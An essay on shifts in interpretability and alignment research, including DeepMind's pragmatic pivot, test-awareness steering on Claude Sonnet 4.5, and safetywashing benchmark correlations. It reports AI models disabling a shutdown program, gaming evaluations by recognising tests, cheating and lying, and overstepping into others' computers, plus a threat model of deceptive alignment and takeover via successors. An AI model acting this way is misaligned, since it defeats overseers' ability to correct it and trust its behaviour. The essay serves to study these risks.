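Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would provide a readable version of any activation. The team tried to lower the autoencoders' reconstruction error without using more features at once. It often measured this error by replacing a language model's original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model predicted text. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this approach a significant tactical error.

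Zero error would have been a clear success, but nobody expected it, and nobody knew how much it mattered to reduce the error without eliminating it. In 2024 OpenAI reported that when GPT-4's activations passed through a large autoencoder, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. This could mean that the autoencoder had captured most of what GPT-4 does, or that it had lost whatever made GPT-4 better than a model trained with far less computing power. The error is also an average over ordinary text, so it is a poor measure of how well the autoencoder captures rare computations, which might include a plan to deceive someone.

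DeepMind's team also noticed that larger autoencoders found new concepts in what smaller ones had left out, so the missing part contained real information as well as noise. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the team announced its change of direction, Nanda admits that he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

Those months look like a brief case of goal drift. Nobody had decided to make lower error the goal, and the team still justified the work by the understanding it was supposed to produce.

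### The negative results of 2025

The team learned more once it tested what people could do with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One test used *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect, for example, whether a user's request is harmful. An ordinary probe uses all the activations. The team predicted that a probe restricted to a few readable SAE features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of request, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

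The prediction was mostly wrong. Ordinary probes remained nearly perfect on unfamiliar requests, while the SAE probes did noticeably worse. SAEs also did poorly at *unlearning*, or removing particular knowledge from a model. In March 2025, Kramár and others on the team published these findings in "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks..." and announced that they would make SAE research a lower priority. DeepMind does mention one study where SAEs helped detect personal information, though SAEs were outperformed on English-only data.

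SAEs were much better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Two researchers the team supervised were studying why models invent facts, and happened to find features that seemed to indicate whether the model could recall facts about a given person or thing. Changing these features could make the model invent facts about an unknown person or refuse to answer an easy question. Nanda concluded that SAEs are good for generating hypotheses, but work less well than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

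This seems a fair verdict on SAEs, but it is weaker evidence about the founding goal of full understanding. A probe can be accurate without explaining anything, so someone who wants full understanding needn't care that probes outperformed SAEs. The failed prediction should worry them more. The team had made it in advance, from the idea that SAEs find the units the model really uses, and Lakatos would have counted its failure against the programme.

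The problem SAEs were built to solve, that single neurons are hard to interpret, may also have been smaller than researchers thought. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) went back to single neurons, which need no autoencoder. The neurons they selected usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap conclude from this and a companion study that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed.

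### DeepMind's pivot

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced that they had replaced reverse engineering with *pragmatic interpretability*, which means working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. Earlier that year, Wiblin had interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast and reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead.

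The eight researchers were disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own. They saw no sign that the errors left by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would go away. When researchers delete a component to learn what it does, later components often compensate, so the component looks less important than it is. Most of the field's methods also explain only a single pass through the network, which produces one word or part of a word. Current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before answering, choosing each word partly at random and using it as input for the next.

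Another, more hopeful reason was that researchers could now study behaviours they had previously speculated about. Models had begun to do things that safety researchers had worried about for years, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks.

The team still could not rule out that reverse engineering would work with more time and money, and it wanted the research to continue as one bet among several. Its answer to the objection that it was just giving up was "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". It added that its real goal had always been for advanced AI to go well, and that it felt great about its chances of helping with that. But it conceded in a footnote that in practice it had mainly pursued deep understanding for its own sake and hoped that safety would benefit. Sociologists would call this goal displacement, and the pivot was partly an attempt to undo it.

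In a companion post, Google DeepMind said it wanted to investigate individual cases of bad model behavior instead. If a model puts a security hole into important monitoring software, for example, people need to know whether it was scheming or merely confused, because the two call for very different responses. Investigators can collect evidence about the incident without explaining the whole network. The team describes this as a change from trying to prove a model innocent of everything to trying to incriminate it in a particular case.

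### North Stars and proxy tasks

The team's method is meant to stop researchers from fooling themselves. Researchers first choose a *North Star*, an intermediate goal on the way to safe advanced AI, such as getting models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. They then choose a proxy task that they can carry out on today's models. Those who prefer to follow their curiosity can look for a proxy task later, but the team recommends checking after about two weeks whether the work has led to one.

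Researchers should judge a proxy task by imagining that they have succeeded at it and asking whether they would believe they were closer to their ultimate goal. Reconstruction error fails this test, because halving it would give a researcher no particular reason to think that a deceptive AI had become easier to catch.

A better example is an experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other researchers, who didn't know the goal, to discover it. Success would be evidence that the researchers' tools can find hidden goals. But DeepMind's team points out that the researchers had access to the training data, and some of the documents in it were so obviously suspicious that a good search engine could have found them. Researchers investigating a real deceptive AI couldn't count on finding such documents.

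Once they have a task, researchers should try the simplest methods first, even those that don't look inside the network. The team did this when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. When the model learned that it would be switched off before it could finish a series of maths problems, it sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when explicitly asked not to interfere. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied.

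DeepMind's team did not examine any activations in this work. The team says that its new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, so the name no longer fits, and that it doesn't much care what anyone calls the approach. String theorists, by contrast, kept their name while their subject changed.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

DeepMind's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, which put a model in an invented situation where it could do something wrong, such as blackmail someone. The rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0 percent. But Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognising when it was in a test, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

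Rewriting the tests to be more realistic would help only for a while, since models keep getting better at spotting artificial situations. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to change what the model believed about its situation instead. The method, called *steering*, takes only a few steps:

1. Give the model a prompt saying that it is in a test and record its activations.
2. Do the same with a prompt saying that it is talking to a real user.
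3. Subtract the second list of numbers from the first. The difference, v, is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test".
4. Run the misalignment tests again, subtracting a multiple of v from the activations while the model works.

After steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. The steering direction came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this, although DeepMind's team would have predicted in 2024 that they would make this kind of steering easier. Nanda told his audience, with an expletive, that the ambitious work had been basically useless here.

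The tests were artificial and the steering only partly removed the model's suspicion, so the 8 percent does not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Besides "this is a test", v may also contain part of what makes the model behave well, in which case subtracting v would cause misbehaviour that would never otherwise occur. DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check.

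I think the choice of direction is a bigger worry. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail, so Lindsey's team had to explore further. If researchers keep looking until misbehaviour appears, they will tend to settle on directions that produce it. DeepMind's team warns against choosing a direction because it produces misbehaviour. Still, the experiment showed that the original score of zero could not be trusted, which was the most urgent thing to know before releasing the model.

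The example supports using simple tools more than it supports planning research around proxy tasks. Lindsey's team began by asking what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. According to DeepMind's post, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not especially helpful along the way. His team had early access to new models that hardly anyone else had examined, so exploring out of curiosity was more likely to produce useful findings.

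### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied on 5 December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he described as his personal opinion. He compared testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing occasional messages. Each message gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger shows what the program is doing at every step, and programmers who start using one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong.

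Gao also argues that advanced AI will probably differ a great deal from today's models. If people know why a safety method works, they can tell which changes would break it, but a method that merely seems to work may fail without warning.

Gao also argues that ambitious research does have good measures of progress. To test a claim about what a feature means, researchers can replace its real values with values predicted from the explanation and see whether the model still works. To test a circuit, they can disable everything outside it. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers must use weaker ones for now. Gao wants the field to adopt stricter tests as it improves, and to reward rigour even when the result looks no more impressive than the last one.

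His evidence comes from *sparse circuits*. His team trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. One model learned to close quoted text in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention head copies that type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark.

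Gao says his team can explain behaviours like this with about half a dozen neurons and *attention channels*, the individual numbers that an attention head works with. The 2022 circuit for "Mary" had more than two dozen heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. The new circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test. They still worked when the team replaced everything outside them with its average value over all kinds of text.

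This is progress towards the founding goal, but on an easier problem, because Gao's team trained new models to be readable, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. The sparse models need at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which supports DeepMind's doubt that such methods will become efficient enough for the most capable systems. Gao accepts that sparse training can't be scaled up that far. He hopes it will lead to a fully readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that studying it would show how to do the same for GPT-2.

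A reader of Gao's post objected that full understanding is impossible in principle, because a capable AI absorbs so much of the world's detail that no person could hold a complete explanation in mind. The reader argued that looking up only the part relevant to one question doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. If the aim is only to be more reliable than other methods, the reader saw no reason to call that aim ambitious.

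The objection is a strong one against claims of certainty, but it mostly doesn't undermine Gao's comparison with debugging. Programmers benefit from being able to inspect any part of an operating system, even though they don't hold the whole system in their heads. Nanda had made a related argument earlier in 2025, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that people who rightly distrust outward behaviour often forget that interpretability has equally deep problems, including superposition and errors in its tools.

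Another reader gave an argument for Gao's side that seems better to me. If developers train a model until a pragmatic tool stops finding bad thoughts, the model may learn to hide those thoughts from the tool. A deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause instead, and might be harder to evade.

Most of the field had not yet followed DeepMind into pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse engineering, while *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability.

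### Whether the metric crowds out understanding

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a May 2026 blog post, Yogesh argues that research can't serve understanding and a safety metric at once. Work on a model's internals is slow and expensive. If people judge it by whether it improves a metric, it has to compete with cheaper methods that don't examine the internals. Only projects that beat those methods will survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit to one aim or the other.

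His example is a method that Anthropic had just published in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method uses two copies of a language model. The first describes a list of activations in ordinary English, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

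The method works well in practice. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used it to find cases where Claude believed it was in a test but didn't say so, and they confirmed their findings with other methods. AI agents also did better with it than without it at investigating a model that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular description, and that the descriptions might include thoughts that aren't there. Yogesh concludes that the method provides no mechanistic explanation and may also mislead people about safety.

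He is right about the first part. One unexplained network is describing another, which is very different from the circuit for cars. The second part is a reason to check the descriptions, as the researchers did, rather than discard them. Reconstruction error is used again here to train the tool, but the researchers judge the tool by whether it helps find hidden problems, as DeepMind had recommended.

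The larger worry is that researchers will stop checking whether a proxy task still serves its North Star. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports DeepMind's pivot, warns that the harder researchers work on a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from that goal. DeepMind's team had already made this point with the example of a lie detector that picks up only thoughts like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test full of such thoughts but miss a model that lies without them. The team's remedy is to keep checking the task against the North Star and replace it when it no longer serves that goal. But nobody has to do this, and a team with a rising score has little incentive to look for reasons to distrust it.

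### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed direction over the past year. It now concentrates on work that it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team had wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, with special weight on the next two to five.

Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what safety work now requires. One is that models increasingly reason without writing out the steps. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people will have to inspect activations to find reasoning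 that no longer appears in the text.

Another reason is the growing number of real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it access. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious. Such a search can find what a model did, but whether the model believed its targets were real is a question about its internal state. DeepMind's team had predicted a year earlier that investigators would need to answer such questions.

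Lindsey also wants to know how training shapes a model's character, because alignment training often changes behaviour only in situations close to those used in training. If researchers understood why, they could predict where alignment training would fail.

The team is keeping some basic science, mainly on how models think and how they apply what they have learned to new situations. This research describes a model at several levels and doesn't require breaking everything down into circuits. Anthropic lists recent studies of how emotion concepts affect Claude's behaviour and of a "mental workspace", where Claude holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. The workspace study also has a practical use, since a monitor would need to find such thoughts. The team has also kept its older tools, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, includes a new variety of sparse autoencoder.

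Both pivots count as refocusing because each team named its old goal, said that it was no longer the main one and gave reasons that others could dispute. DeepMind's reasons included a failed prediction about its own method, which is rare in the earlier cases. Anthropic's argument depends more on urgency, which is a good reason to investigate incidents now but doesn't show that full understanding is out of reach. People who still want full understanding can fairly ask who will work on it. Some readers of DeepMind's post had already asked whether alignment research as a whole was lowering its aims.

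The new goal is not yet secure either. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Lindsey's update, Anthropic considers its methods for monitoring activations too unreliable to be its main defence. For now it uses them to catch problems that other monitoring might miss.

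## The dispute over whether alignment research has lowered its aims

Some readers of Google DeepMind's December 2025 post on pragmatic interpretability, including Richard Ngo, thought alignment research as a whole was lowering its aims. In a long comment, Ngo wrote that large parts of the field were "not even aspiring to be the type of thing that could solve misalignment". His examples included the tests of AI capabilities that Beth Barnes now works on, Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios of how AI might develop, Evan Hubinger's deliberately misaligned models, alarming demonstrations, and SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate large AI models. He thought most of the field was really trying to persuade politicians.

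He worried less about older researchers than about newcomers, who might give up on a fundamental science of intelligence "before they even know what they've given up on". Many of the older researchers who had once hoped for such a science no longer thought it possible, but they knew what they had given up.

Ngo partly blamed the habit of justifying each project by its expected effect on the world. Newton and Darwin could not have forecast what their theories would be good for, and he doubted they would have got far if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. DeepMind's team had anticipated this objection and thought it might be right. The team wanted some researchers to follow their curiosity, but expected too many to do so anyway because they enjoy it.

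### Incremental work and Ngo's correction

Rohin Shah, who leads safety research at Google DeepMind, asked Ngo to acknowledge that some people simply believe incremental work can greatly reduce the risk. He argued that most progress happens this way, and that measures such as reading models' written reasoning or limiting the damage a misaligned model can do might prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could know beforehand that they would be enough. Another participant did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought large reductions in risk were possible without a solution. Kokotajlo was surprised to be on the list, since his group writes plans meant to solve nearly all the problems at once.

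Ngo then conceded that he had used "marginalist" for two different complaints. The first was that some people no longer try to make models more aligned and work for political results instead, and his list was about them. The second was that others do try, but as engineers, which is how he described Shah's examples. He wanted more science, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He considered ambitious interpretability science and pragmatic interpretability nominally engineering, but he thought the pragmatic kind could become politics. For example, a method that stops models from behaving differently in tests might mainly serve as evidence to show politicians and company leaders.

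The correction makes the charge more precise but weaker. Nobody expected a California law to align a model, so drafting it did not lower a technical aim. That work supports Ngo's charge only if it drew people away from technical research.

Shah had assumed that Ngo thought a catastrophe likely, and was surprised to learn that he puts the chance below 50 percent. Shah believes that success in complicated situations usually follows a logistic curve,

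p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where p is the chance of success and x can stand for how well people have prepared. A small improvement in x raises p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1 percent, so the same piece of engineering does some 25 times as much good when the outcome is in doubt as when it is nearly hopeless. Someone as hopeful as Ngo should therefore value engineering.

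Shah allowed for exceptions, such as when people cannot tell which changes are improvements. He thought few people would hold that view, but it is close to Ngo's. Ngo cannot tell whether evaluations, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or most policy work have done good or harm, and he considers little of the field besides agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability robustly good. Shah accepts that any project might backfire, but expects the work as a whole to reduce the risk substantially.

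Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made nearly the opposite complaint about interpretability. He thinks the field held on to an ambitious aim for too long, whereas Ngo thinks it is letting go too soon. Hendrycks thanked Neel Nanda for announcing DeepMind's change of direction, adding, "Most people pivot quietly." But he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship", particularly of Chris Olah, for keeping the approach dominant for years. Hendrycks has a better claim to foresight than most critics, because he deliberately left interpretability out of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a 2021 survey of research priorities. However, that omission did not predict how interpretability would fail, and the sparse autoencoders that disappointed DeepMind's team came two years later.

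### Hubinger's case that the hard part is still ahead

Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work. In November 2025, shortly before Ngo put him on the list, he published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal memo. He considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but argues that researchers have faced only the easy versions of the problem. He uses Olah's scale of difficulty, which includes the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a central question in the theory of computation. If developers only had to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect, alignment would be about as hard as building the steam engine. Hubinger thinks it could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that the evidence so far does little to rule this out.

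People can still check models' work by reading it, so nobody has yet had to oversee a system they cannot follow. Models have pretended to be aligned, but they wrote down their reasons where researchers could find them. In early 2024 Hubinger had put the chance of catastrophe from pretraining on text alone at 5 to 10 percent, and he has since lowered it to 1 to 5 percent. He had given 10 to 15 percent to the danger that further training brings out a misaligned character the model picked up from its text. He gave the highest figure, 20 to 25 percent, to training on long tasks in the real world, and this still worries him most:

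1. Developers train a model on tasks such as running a company. Money and influence help with almost any such task, so the training rewards acquiring them.
2. With enough of this training, the model becomes an agent with consistent long-term goals.
3. Whatever those goals are, the agent can usually protect them best by behaving as its developers want until they deploy it.
4. Its results then look good, so the training no longer corrects its goals.

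Hardly anyone had trained models this way by 2025, so the good behaviour of models that year was weak evidence about the danger. In June 2026 Shah said that developers were running reinforcement learning on tasks of a week at most. He said he would expect models trained on such tasks to grab short-term reward rather than seek power, but this is reassuring only while the tasks stay short.

Hubinger's essay also bears on Ngo's list. Hubinger gives two reasons for building deliberately misaligned models. Researchers can test remedies on them because, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains, they can measure whether a remedy works. The models also produce evidence that could persuade the rest of the world to invest in the hard problems. Ngo was right about the second purpose, but testing remedies is plainly an attempt to align models.

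One optimistic reader answered that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls, and that each aligned model can help align a slightly smarter one. Hubinger called this the main hope, but pointed out that a misaligned model need not take over the world itself. If it helps design its successor, it can make the successor loyal to its own goals and leave the takeover to that model. He also argued that exponential progress keeps widening the gap between one model and the next. A reply compared capability to sound, where pressure can grow exponentially while loudness seems to rise in even steps.

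Pessimists thought Hubinger had conceded far too much. He had written that choosing between what Claude 3 Opus and what a median human would want after ideal reflection would be a close call, and that he would probably choose Claude. One reader said Claude had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to that standard. The reader compared Hubinger to the builders of BACON, an early program that looked for numerical patterns in data. They had thought they were much closer to an artificial scientist than they were.

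In January 2026, Jan Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He had been nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily by reinforcement learning cheated on tests and lied. Automated audits then showed large improvements within six months, often after simple changes to the training data. Lindsey's steering experiment had already cast doubt on Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score, but Leike thinks models' awareness of being tested explains only a small part of the improvement.

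Leike agrees with Hubinger that people are still working "on easy mode". His team spent much of 2025 on overseeing hard tasks that have no clear measure of success, and made little progress. He is more hopeful mainly because he still plans to hand the hardest problems to an automated researcher. A reader objected that copies of one model would share the same subtle errors of judgement, whereas human scientists catch each other's mistakes partly because they make different ones.

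Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, takes a position between the two in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He finds that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. Critics replied that developers keep training against the misbehaviour they can see, so a model will eventually look aligned whether or not it is.

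### Did alignment research make things worse?

By late August 2026 Ngo had gone further, arguing in *What just happened?* that standards for what counts as alignment research have fallen so far that the term no longer separates safety work from work that makes AI more powerful. One example is WebGPT, a system that could search the web. OpenAI was building it when Ngo joined in 2021, and he remembers a colleague defending it as alignment research because models that look things up would be more honest. As he understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. Also in 2021, Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly".

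Ngo also disputes an argument about *overhangs*, meaning unused opportunities that could make later progress dangerously sudden. Paul Christiano had used it to defend RLHF, saying that without RLHF people would underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. Ngo replies that starting earlier normally lets people get more done. Researchers applied the argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness. Each time they assumed that some other factor would slow later progress, but no such factor remains if they speed up all of them.

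Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, took Ngo's criticism seriously because he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself. He agreed that the overhang arguments look poor in hindsight, and said he would change his own approach if Ngo could show that Christiano's had made things worse, but he did not think Ngo had done so. He argued that even a solution to the deepest problems of alignment would probably make today's models more useful, so a method may be worth having even if it speeds up AI. He also considered RLHF a sensible first step, since without it researchers could not have told whether debate worked because of the arguments or merely because people had provided labels.

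Marks added that things could be much worse, since models might not have written out readable reasoning, or might have caused far more damage. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck.

Ngo's history is good evidence that people stretched the word "alignment". It is weaker evidence of harm, and he says he cannot reliably judge whether faster progress has been bad for the world. He claims more firmly that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend should not have great power.

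Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague on systems of many interacting agents, described the drawbacks of behaving as Ngo recommends. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. It published none of them and went back to theory. Kulveit wrote that nobody gives credit for steps not taken. For some time, the group had trouble keeping people and raising money.

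The same incentives affect newcomers. An earlier essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, described how they tend to move from hard problems to easy ones, sometimes before they have properly understood the hard one. One commenter on Ngo's essay thought many junior researchers had taken up AI control, which aims to keep even a misaligned model from doing damage, without learning why senior researchers chose it. The commenter suggested they spend six weeks reading before running any experiments. These are impressions, but they are the most direct support for Ngo's fear about the next generation.

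### Where the effort goes

Head counts partly support Ngo's view. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500, which raised its share of the field from a quarter to about 45 percent. But technical research still doubled in size, even though its share fell.

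The figures for interpretability fit his account less well. *Shallow Review* estimated that 100 to 200 people worked on reverse engineering, which would be between a sixth and a third of all technical researchers if the two counts cover the same population. That is a large group for an aim the field has supposedly abandoned, and reverse engineering is one of the two areas Ngo trusts most. The estimate predates Anthropic's change of priorities.

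Other entries look more like the work he complains about. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 34 papers on testing what models can do and 13 on how well they act on their own. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) describes the filters and monitors that developers build "on top of an unsafe model", and classes the approach as engineering. Such work may prevent a great deal of harm, but it is not intended to align the underlying model.

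All these numbers are rough. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says its compilers are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers among the people associated with that agenda, though neither works on it full-time. Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought it had missed dozens of organisations. Counting papers also favours subjects where papers are quick to write.

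A bigger limitation is that the categories describe methods rather than aims. If two people run the same test of a model, one to improve its training and the other to alarm a legislator, both fall in the same category. The counts also don't distinguish an experienced researcher who has given up on theory from a newcomer who never considered it.

Two calls for proposals in 2025 and a later grant to Resolution suggest that funders are still willing to support ambitious theoretical work, though they don't show how many good researchers want to do it. In February Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Most of the areas were experimental, but a few were theoretical. In July the British AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research that sought specialists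 in subjects such as complexity theory and game theory.

### Time, and whether methods carry over

Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If it is about as hard as developing the steam engine, Shah's incremental methods may be enough, and Ngo's kind of science would be useful but not urgent. If it is closer in difficulty to the Apollo program, good results on today's models are weak evidence that the field is on course to solve it.

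The time available matters as much, and a short deadline can weaken the case for either side. Ngo says that scientific breakthroughs often take decades just to win recognition, which makes them a poor bet if superintelligence is a year or two away. A short deadline also hurts incremental work, because it leaves fewer chances to learn from failures. Ngo advises researchers to panic less about short timelines, and he doubts that AI will improve its own software so fast that hardware will barely limit it.

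It is also unclear which partial methods will still work on stronger systems. Hubinger expects interpretability to keep working longer than behavioural tests. A more capable model can act better when it knows it is in a test, but he sees no clear reason why it would get better at not thinking about the test. Marks hopes to proceed one generation of AI at a time. Each generation must not take over and must be useful enough to help people make the next one safe, so even a small improvement in one model is worth having.

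Ngo replied that developers have no reliable measure of how close a takeover is, and could go on believing the plan was working until it failed. He compared them to a British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and kept control only while the people he ruled stayed divided. Copies of one model, all trained to have the same character, might unite much more easily. Marks and Ngo agreed to continue the argument in person.

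## Tests for telling refocusing from drift

Ngo and Shah disagreed about whether alignment research had lowered its aims, and they had no agreed way to find out. Lakatos thought only hindsight could settle such matters, which is little help to a funder or a student who has to choose now. Five questions are worth asking when a community changes its goal, or within a few years of the change:

1. Did the community state the change and give reasons? A dated document is the best evidence.
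2. Is there an argued path from the new goal to the founding one, and could events show that it is false? "This will help eventually" does not qualify. A community that openly drops its founding goal owes nobody a path, but it should then stop using that goal to raise money.
3. Has the new work produced results that outsiders did not expect? This is a looser form of Lakatos's criterion. Outsiders matter because insiders choose the problems and also decide which ones are important.
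4. Does the community's measure of success track the founding goal?
5. Does anyone still work on the founding goal? If so, the field can more easily reverse a mistake.

Documents are enough to answer the first two. The fourth needs data, and AI safety researchers have collected an unusual amount of it.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. Most of them worked at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, and he contributed the idea. They use "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Their method has three steps:

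1. Take the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model, known as the *first principal component*. It captured about 71 percent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.
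3. Rank the models by this score and by their score on a safety benchmark, with the safest first, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the second and third swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

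The capability tests agreed with one another at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for the chat models of early 2024:

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 |
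| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| TAP | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

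About half of the benchmarks examined tracked capability closely. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety.

The choice of metric could determine the result. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. The *Brier score*, a common measure of calibration, adds to the calibration error a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model gives every answer with 95 percent confidence and is right 95 percent of the time, while another gives every answer with 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the added term is 0.05 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a metric that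 keeps only the calibration error.

Ren and colleagues overstated their case against scalable oversight. They concluded that many of its methods "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement", because models' scores on QuALITY and another test used in that research rose with capability. But those scores came from models answering the questions themselves. The debate experiments measured how much a debate improved the accuracy of a judge who had not read the story the questions were about, and that improvement could change independently of the debaters' own scores.

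### Replies and newer measurements

One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the group's post about the study, objected that the correlations describe the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Later models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so capability and safety would rise together even if neither caused the other. Someone could also lower a correlation by picking models that had received extra safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the results depend on the choice of models and capability tests, but defended them as a practical starting point. According to the post, TruthfulQA had tracked scale less closely among weaker models.

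*One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks, shows one way to control for time. It subtracts from each score the part predicted by the model's release date and analyses the remainder. The abilities found in the remainder are still strongly correlated, so a shared trend over time does not fully explain the correlation. The subtraction also removes some real progress, a limitation acknowledged in the study.

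A safety benchmark can be good even if its scores correlate negatively with capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that such a benchmark measures potential for harm, so GPT-5 may deserve a worse score than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

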